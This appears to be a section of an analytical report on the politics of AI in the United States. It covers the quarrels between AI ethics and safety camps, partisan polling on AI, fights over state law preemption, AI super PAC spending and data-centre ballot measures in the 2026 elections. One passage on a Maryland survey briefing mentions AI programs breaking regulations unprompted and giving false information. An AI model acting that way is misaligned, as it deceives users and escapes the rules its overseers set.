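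Critics pointed out that Ngo worked at OpenAI, which was seeking far more power than any campaign group and might benefit from a weaker safety movement. Ngo says he focused on the safety community because people already expect companies to seek power. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* criticizes all three factions.

Will Aldred replied that safety campaigners could instead get better at winning power struggles. Lukas Gloor thought that people who don't take AI risk seriously are somewhat likely to lack important kinds of competence, though he thought this was much less true of policy officials than of machine-learning scientists and AI laboratory staff. Ngo answered that people who do take the risk seriously often lack the skill of acting well in complex, fast-moving situations.

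Other critics doubted that power-seeking had caused the backlash. Accelerationists want fast progress, so they would presumably have opposed any serious restriction. Ngo accepted that the opposition already existed but thought that attacks on open-source AI had given it an enemy to organise against. His examples fit his theory, but also the simpler theory that people resist rules that would hurt their interests, as oil companies did with climate policy. A better test of his theory would be whether equally strict proposals meet less resistance when they come from groups with little money or influence.

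A reviewer of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* later argued that Ngo, its author, underestimated how hard it is to avoid polarisation. The reviewer expects American elections to divide the parties over AI safety as voters pay more attention to it, so campaigners would have to choose between publicity and cross-party agreement. Data centres are a partial counterexample, since they became a prominent issue while majorities of both parties opposed having one nearby.

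### Group hostility or real disagreement?

Some of the dispute between ethics and safety researchers resembles hostility between parties. Bristow and colleagues document ethics researchers calling fear of extinction a fetish and a pseudo-religion, and people in the safety camp dismissing concerns about bias as "pet issues". Some critics trace the safety camp's ideas to eugenics, a charge its members consider a smear. The camps also differ in background, much as political parties now differ in religion and lifestyle. Critics describe safety researchers as mostly white men from elite universities, so a professional disagreement can become an argument about privilege.

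Sherif's experiments, in which groups of holiday campers competed with each other, are a closer match for this split than Tajfel's, in which the groups had nothing to fight over. Ethics and safety researchers want the same officials' attention and sometimes the same grants, and some ethics researchers' careers suffered because they raised their concerns. Nobody seems to have surveyed the few thousand specialists about how they feel towards each other, so a small number of harsh writers may make the camps look more hostile than they are.

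Much of the disagreement would remain even if everyone were polite, because people differ on how likely an AI catastrophe is and how soon it could happen. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, and a project would reduce the risk by one ten-thousandth of its current level. Someone who puts the current risk at 10% should expect the project to save 80,000 lives. Someone who puts it at 0.001% should expect it to save eight, and would sensibly spend the money on people AI is harming now. Timing also matters, since a danger 50 years away leaves more time to deal with present harms first.

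Even people who agreed on how likely each harm was could disagree about whom to protect first. A wrongful arrest caused by faulty facial recognition harms a particular person, often from a group that already faces discrimination, while extinction would harm everyone. Someone who simply counts lives would prioritise preventing extinction if its probability is high enough, but someone who gives extra weight to disadvantaged people may still prioritise preventing wrongful arrests.

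People in the safety camp disagree about whether to trust AI companies. Justen reports that people close to Yudkowsky tend to see Anthropic as hypocritical for building the technology it warns about. Many around Open Philanthropy think a cautious company at the forefront can develop safety methods and push its rivals to adopt better standards. Loyalty to the camp cannot explain this disagreement, because both sides belong to it.

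## Do citizens divide over AI along party lines?

People who work on AI risks chose sides after years of argument. Most citizens have thought about AI far less, so their views could still line up with party, age, occupation or nothing in particular. American poll results differ depending on whether the question is about worry, use, trust in AI companies or support for rules. Democrats and Republicans use AI about equally and mostly want the government to regulate it, but their views of the companies that make it have diverged since 2024.

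### Who worries about AI?

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In 2021, 37% were more concerned. In June 2026, 52% of the 3,488 adults surveyed were more concerned, and only 9% were more excited (Pew Research Center 2026).

Republicans used to be more concerned about AI than Democrats, but the gap had closed by June 2025. Republicans were about 15 points more likely to be mainly concerned in both 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). In June 2025, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were mainly concerned, Anderson and Bishop (2025) report in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Their figures come from a survey of 5,023 adults and count independents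 with the party they lean towards. The Democratic figure had risen from 31% in 2021 and 46% in 2023, while the Republican figure had fallen by 9 points since 2023.

Donald Trump's enthusiasm for AI may explain why Republicans became calmer, but not most of the increase in worry among Democrats, three-quarters of which had happened by 2023, when Joe Biden was president. Republicans' worry rose by a similar amount between 2021 and 2023, so supporters of both parties were probably reacting to the technology, and perhaps to ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

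Questions about particular effects of AI divide the parties more than general questions do. The table shows the share of each party's supporters who expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years. Its figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gives full results from the June–July survey of 1,320 adults and from an earlier survey of 1,330 in February and March.

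| Expected negative effect on... | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 41% | 36% | 5 points |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 points |
| Privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 points |
| Accuracy of news and information | 57% | 45% | 12 points |
| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 points |
| The environment | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

With groups of this size, a gap of less than about 7 points could easily be due to chance, so the first row is weak evidence of a difference between the parties. The gap is widest on the environment, which divided the parties long before chatbots existed. That fits the idea that people understand a new technology through disputes they already know. On medical research, where there is no obvious dispute of this kind, 57% of each party expected AI to do good.

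Age mattered more than party on the general question. Among adults under 30, 47% expected AI to affect the country badly, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Young voters lean towards the Democrats, so some of the apparent party difference may be generational.

The most recent large poll, conducted in September 2026 by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked Americans about the speed of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought it too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, with concern in both parties. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to make it a priority to protect workers and keep AI under human control.

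### Who uses it?

Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, analysed Gallup survey answers from 17,369 American workers in 2024 and 2025 about how often they used AI in their jobs. In the second quarter of 2024, 13.2% of Democrats and 9.6% of Republicans used AI at least weekly. By the last quarter of 2025, the figures were 27.8% and 22.5%. The gap grew from 3.6 to 5.3 percentage points but narrowed in relative terms. Democrats were 38% more likely than Republicans to be weekly users at the start of the period and 24% more likely at the end.

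Most of this difference comes from the work people do. In the sample, 57% of Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of Republicans. When Bloom and Makridis compared people with similar education, industries and occupations, the gap disappeared, and in some analyses it reversed. An accountant who votes Republican seems about as likely to use AI as one who votes Democratic. This is quite unlike the response to Covid-19 vaccines, which many Republicans refused.

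The study leaves out people who never named a party and counts other independents with the party they last named, so it provides little evidence about the Americans least attached to either side. The raw difference also still matters, despite the controls. Robots mostly affected places that voted Republican, whereas Democrats hold slightly more of the jobs that language models could change. If AI raises office workers' pay or replaces them, more of the people affected will be Democrats.

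Outside work, Democrats and Republicans use AI about equally often. In Annenberg's summer survey, which asked about any use in the past month, 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans said they had used AI many times or almost every day.

The partisan gap in concern about losing one's own job can depend on how the question is worded. Gallup asked people how likely they were to lose their jobs to technology or AI within five years, and 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought it at least somewhat likely. In its spring survey, Annenberg asked how worried people were that they could lose their job or some of their hours to AI. 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were worried, although about three in ten of each group were not working. The Annenberg question includes lost hours as well as lost jobs, and it measures worry rather than expectation. Democrats may be more anxious about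 losing their jobs without being more likely to expect it.

### Trust in companies and in the government

The clearest new division is over AI companies. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults that repeated two questions from 2024. The table shows the share of people with little or no confidence, with figures from Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*.

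| Little or no confidence in... | Year | Democrats | Republicans | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 65% | 53% | 59% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% | 62% |
| | 2026 | 74% | 61% | 67% |

Distrust of companies stayed at 59% nationwide while the partisan gap grew from 1 point to 12, so the change was almost entirely sorting by party.

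The Axios Harris Poll 100, which scores the reputations of the most visible brands in America, shows a similar change for individual companies. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by May 2026, according to Axios. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year.

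Anthropic is an exception. Its score differed by only 1 point between the parties, and it ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. The company had angered the Trump administration earlier in the year by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Republicans still rated it about the same as Democrats did, perhaps because many of them hadn't heard about the dispute or some agreed with the company. Either way, voters do not yet support or oppose AI companies as a group.

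Supporters of the party out of the White House have less confidence in the government. Republicans were more sceptical than Democrats by 16 points under Biden, and Democrats are now more sceptical by 13 points under Trump. Pew asked about "the U.S. government", which people naturally take to mean the one in office. CBS News found the same pattern in a 2026 poll, in which most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided.

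Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025 Pew asked 3,605 Americans whom they trusted to regulate AI. Among Democrats, 54% trusted the European Union and 36% trusted the United States. Republicans gave almost the opposite answers, with 33% trusting the European Union and 54% trusting the United States. Few people in either party can have compared the two sets of rules in detail, so their answers probably reflected what they thought of the European Union and of Trump.

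### Support for rules

Majorities of both parties favour regulating AI in nearly every American poll. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reports that likely voters preferred regulation to leaving AI to the free market by 64% to 26% in a September 2026 survey of 1,074 people. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports a 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, in which 68% of respondents, including 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans, supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before companies can release them widely.

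The widest gap in this group is Annenberg's 22 points on whether the government has done "too little" to regulate AI, but it isn't a split between people who want more rules and people who want fewer. Only 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats said "too much". The difference comes from the 31% of Republicans, against 12% of Democrats, who said the government had done about the right amount. A Republican who trusts Trump has a reason to give that answer even if she would welcome strict rules.

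The partisan split over regulation in general has not carried over to AI. In December 2025, Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, asked people which of two dangers worried them more when it came to regulating AI, then asked a similar question about regulating business in general. On business, 65% of Democrats chose one danger and 61% of Republicans chose the other, but 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose the same danger on AI. The group campaigns on AI policy, so its wording deserves some suspicion, but slanted wording would not easily produce agreement on one question and a split on the other.

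The size of the gap varies a good deal with what pollsters ask:

| Statement or proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026) | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| Trust the European Union to regulate AI (Anderson and Bishop, March 2025) | 54% | 33% | 21 points |
| Review the most advanced models before wide release (Star-Telegram, 2026) | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
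| Big technology companies have too much influence over AI policy (Demand Progress, December 2025) | 81% | 74% | 7 points |
| Government has done too much to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026) | 8% | 9% | 1 point |

Two of the smaller gaps are on statements about a specific safeguard or corporate power. The largest are on questions where people judge an institution they already like or dislike.

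Mentioning China also changes the answers. In a Fox News poll of registered voters in December 2025, eight in ten preferred a careful approach to AI that manages the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities of every group chose caution, Democrats more often than Republicans (Balara, 2025). *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports on a Politico poll from September 2026 that made the downside of caution more explicit. In that poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet people were split on whether it would be acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Trump's voters put particular weight on keeping the lead. A politician who wanted to divide the parties over AI safety would probably do better to talk about China than about the risks.

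Wording matters just as much in the dispute over preemption, meaning a federal rule that blocks US states from making their own laws on a subject. When Annenberg asked in the spring who should take the lead in regulating AI, only 15% of each party chose the states. Yet *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that 62% of voters said states should be free to regulate AI, in an Institute for Family Studies survey of almost 6,200 people. People can want Washington to lead without wanting it to stop the states from acting, so both sides can cite a poll.

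In an experiment, Toscano and Stone also told each person about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one position on AI, and asked whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporters of both parties favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children. Republicans nationally were roughly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws, but Republicans in the six states that the survey covered in depth were more hostile. The institute has campaigned against such limits. People are also poor judges of what would change their vote, as Toscano and Stone warn.

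They also tested quotations from public figures without naming the speakers. Voters agreed with Senator Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man" more often than with David Sacks's call to cut red tape, by 44% to 35%. But in Cohen's welfare experiment, students reversed their judgement of a policy when they learned which party backed it. So the test can't show what Republicans would think of Sacks's view if they knew it came from Trump's adviser.

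Between May and August 2026, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed about 39,500 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. Majorities of both parties supported most of the AI policies it tested (*Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?*, 2026). In July, a survey also showed strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and for government-designed tests of AI systems (Baeza Garcia, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*, 2026).

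The Maryland results are weaker evidence than their scale suggests. The researchers chose policies that both parties had supported in their earlier surveys, and they found similar agreement on most of their proposals about abortion and immigration, subjects that still divide the parties. In the earlier surveys, people also read a briefing and weighed arguments for and against each proposal before answering. In a questionnaire from the Program for Public Consultation (2025), for example, people read that some AI programs have broken regulations without being instructed to, given false information and treated some groups unfairly. Answers given after such a briefing may show what voters would think if they had time to study a subject, but not what they think after a month of campaign advertising.

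Opinion can also shift quickly in both parties at once. Between Annenberg's two surveys, whose respondents were mostly the same people, opposition to having new data centres nearby rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. The partisan gap shrank slightly, from 18 points to 15, while the subject was becoming more prominent.

Voters do not clearly favor either party on AI. When Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters in April 2026 which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a gap Fox News does not consider a clear advantage. Rasmussen found a significant Democratic lead in September, but Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party has an edge. Nearly everyone in the Fox poll picked a party, so some probably just named their own.

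### Local officials

Politicians usually differ by party more than voters do. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected county, city and township officials, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. In 2022, 75% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans agreed that the government should regulate AI. By the second survey, ChatGPT had appeared and AI was getting more attention. The figures had risen to 84% and 68%, and the gap between the parties had halved.

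The officials had similar expectations of what AI would do. They disagreed more about remedies, with Democrats keener on higher corporate taxes, stronger competition law and a more generous safety net. Democrats tend to favour these policies anyway, so AI may have given officials another reason to back policies they already supported. The surveys predate Trump's return to office, and some of these Republicans may have changed their minds since.

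### Is it different in other countries?

A survey in seven countries found that political ideology made no significant difference to support for regulating AI. If AI by its nature set left against right, the division should appear in many countries. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7 (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Support was strong in every country, and higher among people who were older, better educated or more worried about AI.

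The researchers then showed people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked at either the national or the international level. Because they combined these features at random, the researchers could measure how much each one changed people's choices. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, about four times the difference that either of the other features made. Left-wing and right-wing people had similar preferences.

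This is good evidence that AI regulation is not a left-wing cause everywhere, but it doesn't contradict the American polls. The analysis of ideology pools all seven countries, so a division in one of them might not show up in the average. It also groups people by ideology instead of party. And almost anyone can agree that AI "requires regulation", including a Trump voter who thinks the president has already done enough.

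Ideology mattered more on questions about what AI systems should say. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans about four reasons for adjusting an AI system's output. People in both countries strongly supported adjustments for accuracy and safety. They were less sure about correcting bias, or about "aspirational" output that shows society as it should be instead of as it is. Political ideology influenced views of aspirational output more in the United States than in Germany.

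American politicians had spent years fighting over this kind of question, with many Republicans accusing social media companies of suppressing conservative speech. A chatbot that deliberately shows more female surgeons than there really are would fit easily into that argument, but a rule against chatbots that help terrorists would not. The German-American comparison suggests that some uses of AI can become partisan while others do not, just as one vaccine became partisan and another for a long time did not.

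Politicians abroad show a clearer left-right pattern than citizens do. Chueri and Törnberg searched 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 for passages about AI and work. They used language models to classify what each speaker expected AI to do and what response they proposed. Of the proposed responses, 55.2% were to promote or invest in AI, 21.8% to regulate or restrict it, 20.6% to train workers, and 2.3% to compensate people who lose out. Parties of the mainstream and radical right mostly wanted to promote AI. The radical left most clearly wanted to restrict it, greens were evenly split, and social democrats leaned towards adoption despite their worries.

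These speeches can't show what voters think, and AI still took up less than 1% of parliamentary speeches in 2026. But the speeches contain a second pattern that resembles the American polls. Parties in government were more likely to call AI an opportunity and to promote it, while opposition parties talked more about threats and regulation. Ministers take credit for investment, and their opponents look for something to criticise. The difference between government and opposition held even when Chueri and Törnberg compared parties of the same family, in the same country and year.

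In many of these parliaments, a party that wants to restrict AI can be small, and large parties of the left and right can both favour adoption. The United States has only two large parties, so when the presidency passes from one to the other, about half of voters go from supporting the government to opposing it. This could explain why Americans' confidence in AI regulation reversed so quickly, without either party's supporters changing their minds about the technology.

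Which party holds the presidency explains the split over AI companies less completely, because Republicans and Democrats distrusted them equally when Biden was president. Several technology leaders have since allied themselves with Trump, and Democrats may be reacting to that. If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, the partisan gap in confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI should reverse again. If Democrats still trust AI companies less than Republicans do at that point, the division will probably have become part of how each party sees big business.

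## What have parties, companies and campaign donors done to the politics of AI?

Most voters in both parties want the government to regulate AI, but by December 2026 Congress had not passed a law governing the most advanced models. Politicians had instead spent two years fighting over whether states may write their own rules and, increasingly, over where companies may build data centres.

### The fight over state laws

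Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes his policy since then as building faster, regulating less and beating China. That left the states as the main source of new rules, which many technology companies and investors wanted Congress to preempt.

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill. Senate Republicans changed the plan so that states with AI laws would risk losing federal broadband money. Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon opposed this version alongside Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. Seventeen Republican governors objected too, and on July 1 the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates how much senators agreed, because a compromise had collapsed hours earlier and even Ted Cruz,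 the provision's main supporter, voted to remove it.

Republican leaders tried again late in the year by proposing to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They gave up in early December after objections from both parties. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law, and New York's governor signed a new AI law later that month.

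Three states now have laws aimed at the companies that build the most advanced models (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026; Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

| Law | Signed | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
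| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Undergo independent audits every year from 2028 |

Democrats control the governorship and legislature in all three states, so none of these laws needed Republican votes, but some Republicans in New York voted for the RAISE Act. Texas, where Republicans controlled the whole state government, also passed an AI law in 2025. Preemption therefore set the White House and its industry allies against state politicians of both parties.

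### Deadlock in September 2026

In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI called for AI development to slow down. Trump dismissed the new safety warnings, blaming "a lot of negative forces", and said that "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, by then his former AI adviser, replied that worried companies could slow themselves down without asking the federal government to restrain their competitors. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made the same argument and rejected an emergency moratorium. He did, however, want Trump, congressional leaders and the companies to meet.

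Democrats in Congress agreed that the problem was urgent but not on what to do about it. Basu describes a wide range of proposals:

- Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, with up to 20 years in prison for violators.
- Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews.
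- Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a committee of both parties with the power to compel testimony.

Republicans were also divided. Hawley was investigating whether AI threatened human existence. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said a warning from Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him that development must slow. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Their plan was the most likely basis for a cross-party coalition, but it had stalled, and Trump could veto any bill Congress passed. Basu thought agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable that year and probably until early 2029.

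Sanders and Bannon both appeared at the "Pro-Human Assembly", a conference held in Washington on September 15 by the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) reports that the audience applauded Casar's call for a ban, and that Sanders told the heads of AI companies to stop pouring money into super PACs. But the speeches by members of the House showed how divided Congress was, and Janssen found it unclear what action would follow.

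This alliance has so far been better at blocking proposals than at writing laws. To defeat preemption in 2025, its members only had to agree that one provision was bad. To write a federal law, they would have to agree on who enforces it, what it forbids and how much power it gives the Trump administration.

On September 29, sixteen days after dismissing the warnings, Trump acted without Congress and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with several companies. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord moved Trump somewhat closer to the people he had criticised. It also spared both parties a vote they would have to defend, but a future president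 could easily drop it.

### Who paid for the AI super PACs?

The industry's donors tried to avoid choosing a party. Each of the two main super PAC networks has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

The super PAC network Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state rules. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors.

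Public First wants stronger safeguards. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred its money from going towards elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the super PACs.

News reports gave very different totals for AI money in the 2026 elections, mostly because they counted different things.

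| Total | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs, of which about $170 million was cryptocurrency money | White |
| Over $180 million | Donations by AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and other political groups, whether or not the groups had spent them | Campaign Legal Center |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
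| $72.3 million | Spending by AI super PACs up to November 6, with $27.9 million from groups favouring light regulation and $44.4 million from groups favouring more | Gage |

The first figure comes from White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), and the second from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The last two figures are close enough that the difference probably comes from how each tracker classifies particular groups. They also show that advocates of stricter rules outspent their opponents, which is easy to miss in reports about "AI money".

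The distinction between AI and cryptocurrency matters most in Ohio, where cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won. Anyone who sees only the $250 million total could easily mistake his win for the AI industry's biggest defeat.

### One primary in New York

Most of the two networks' money went into party primaries. Sledge calculates that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and that, by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

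Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who sought the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had similar views on AI and also campaigned on AI safety.

The network then became more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

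Spending on safe seats can make a super PAC look more successful than it is. White found that Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency network, supported the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Supporting a sure winner may still benefit a donor, because the winner might be grateful, but the win doesn't show that the money changed any votes.

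### How the networks' candidates fared

Democrats won almost everywhere in November 2026. They took seven Senate seats and five governorships from Republicans, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to Friedman (2026) in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*.

The table covers general-election candidates whom the AI groups supported at some stage, as named by Gage and by White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. It leaves out the candidates Leading the Future supported in safe seats. Alliance for a Better Future is a smaller group that promotes AI and supports Republicans.

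| Group | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Alliance for a Better Future | – | 0 of 4 |

All five Democrats won and 11 of the 12 Republicans lost, whichever side of the AI debate had supported them. The only Republican who won, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, was running against an independent. In one Florida district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. In Michigan, Rogers lost despite calling for slower development and having about $1 million in support from Alliance for a Better Future.

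Leading the Future's most expensive competitive race in the general election was in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican senator Darline Graham. Estimates of its spending there range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The AI money may have hurt Graham by making that attack more believable, but the national conditions that defeated her also defeated Republicans who received no AI money.

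Two groups that campaigned against politicians friendly to the AI industry saw all their targets lose. Guardrails Alliance, which gets money from AI workers and teachers' unions, opposed five candidates, and Tomorrow Together, led by Democratic campaign veterans, opposed six. Both opposed Jon Husted of Ohio, so they had ten targets in total, nine of them Republicans. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles. A swing against Republicans cannot explain his defeat, but a single race is not much evidence that the campaigns worked.

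Republicans with AI money did about as badly as other Republicans with heavy outside support. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) calculates that 3% of general-election spending by the main super PAC of Senate Republicans supported the winning side, as did 4% of spending by its House counterpart. For the equivalent Democratic groups, the figures were 100% and 91%. Wealthy individuals also did badly. Gioino's *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's preferred candidate lost in Texas, and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races.

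### Local votes on data centres

Opponents of data centres began winning local votes before November. In April, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, supported requiring public approval for large tax-funded development districts, which can include data centres, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). In June, Monterey Park became the first Californian city to vote for a permanent ban on them, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

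On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have supported or eased construction (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that also covered other kinds of development. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

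These votes are better evidence than a poll in one respect, because they had consequences. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at a Newsweek event that Democrats and Republicans voted similarly in places that passed restrictions. A measure also has its own line on the ballot, so a Republican could oppose a data centre without voting for a Democrat.

But the places that voted were not typical, because residents and councils tend to organise a vote where a developer has proposed something unpopular. *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) used a wider count of 47 measures and found that about 266,000 people voted on them, an average of fewer than 6,000 per measure, and that 77% favoured restrictions. The count of 41 is also broad, since it includes a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage.

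### Did AI help Democrats win?

Polls differ widely on how much AI mattered to voters. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But in an NBC poll in October, only 3% called data centres the most important issue facing the country, and after the election the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI drove the votes of just 1%.

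These results are compatible because the questions differed. A voter may call data centres, prices, corruption and Trump all major factors, but can name only one as the most important. The 56% is therefore a poor estimate of how many votes AI changed, and the 1% leaves out people for whom AI was one reason among several.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community supported Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Many of the Democrats' supporters would have voted for them anyway, so the link between opposing data centres and voting Democratic doesn't show that one caused the other.

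Democrats campaigned as if the issue of data centres would help them. According to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, nearly five times what the AI super PACs spent, and Democrats outspent Republicans on these advertisements by more than three to one. In Ohio, Brown called Husted "the face of data centers". In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wanted to end a tax exemption that could cost the state $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026).

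It is much less clear that these messages worked. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that Democrats who featured data centres prominently in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centres too, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out. Campaigns also choose their subjects to suit the race, so Democrats in difficult seats may have been more likely to advertise on data centres.

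Researchers at the University of Massachusetts argue that Republicans' links with an unpopular industry may have contributed to their defeat (Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026)). The campaign group Climate Power published an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)). Climate Power has an interest in that conclusion, and a party's advantage on one issue may not win it votes, especially when it already leads on almost everything else.

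Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). It found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known at the time to have lost were boosters. We would also need to know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters to show that enthusiasm for AI caused the defeats. If the share was similar, the pattern reflects only that most Republicans in Congress favour AI.

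AI probably helped Democrats mainly by giving them a concrete example to use when talking about the cost of living. That was the most common top concern in NBC's October poll, and voters' chief worry about data centres was that they would raise electricity bills. A Democrat could point to a local data centre that got a tax break while her constituents paid more for power. But Trump and his party were unpopular on nearly every subject, and no available evidence shows that AI decided control of Congress.

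### A party issue or a split in both parties?

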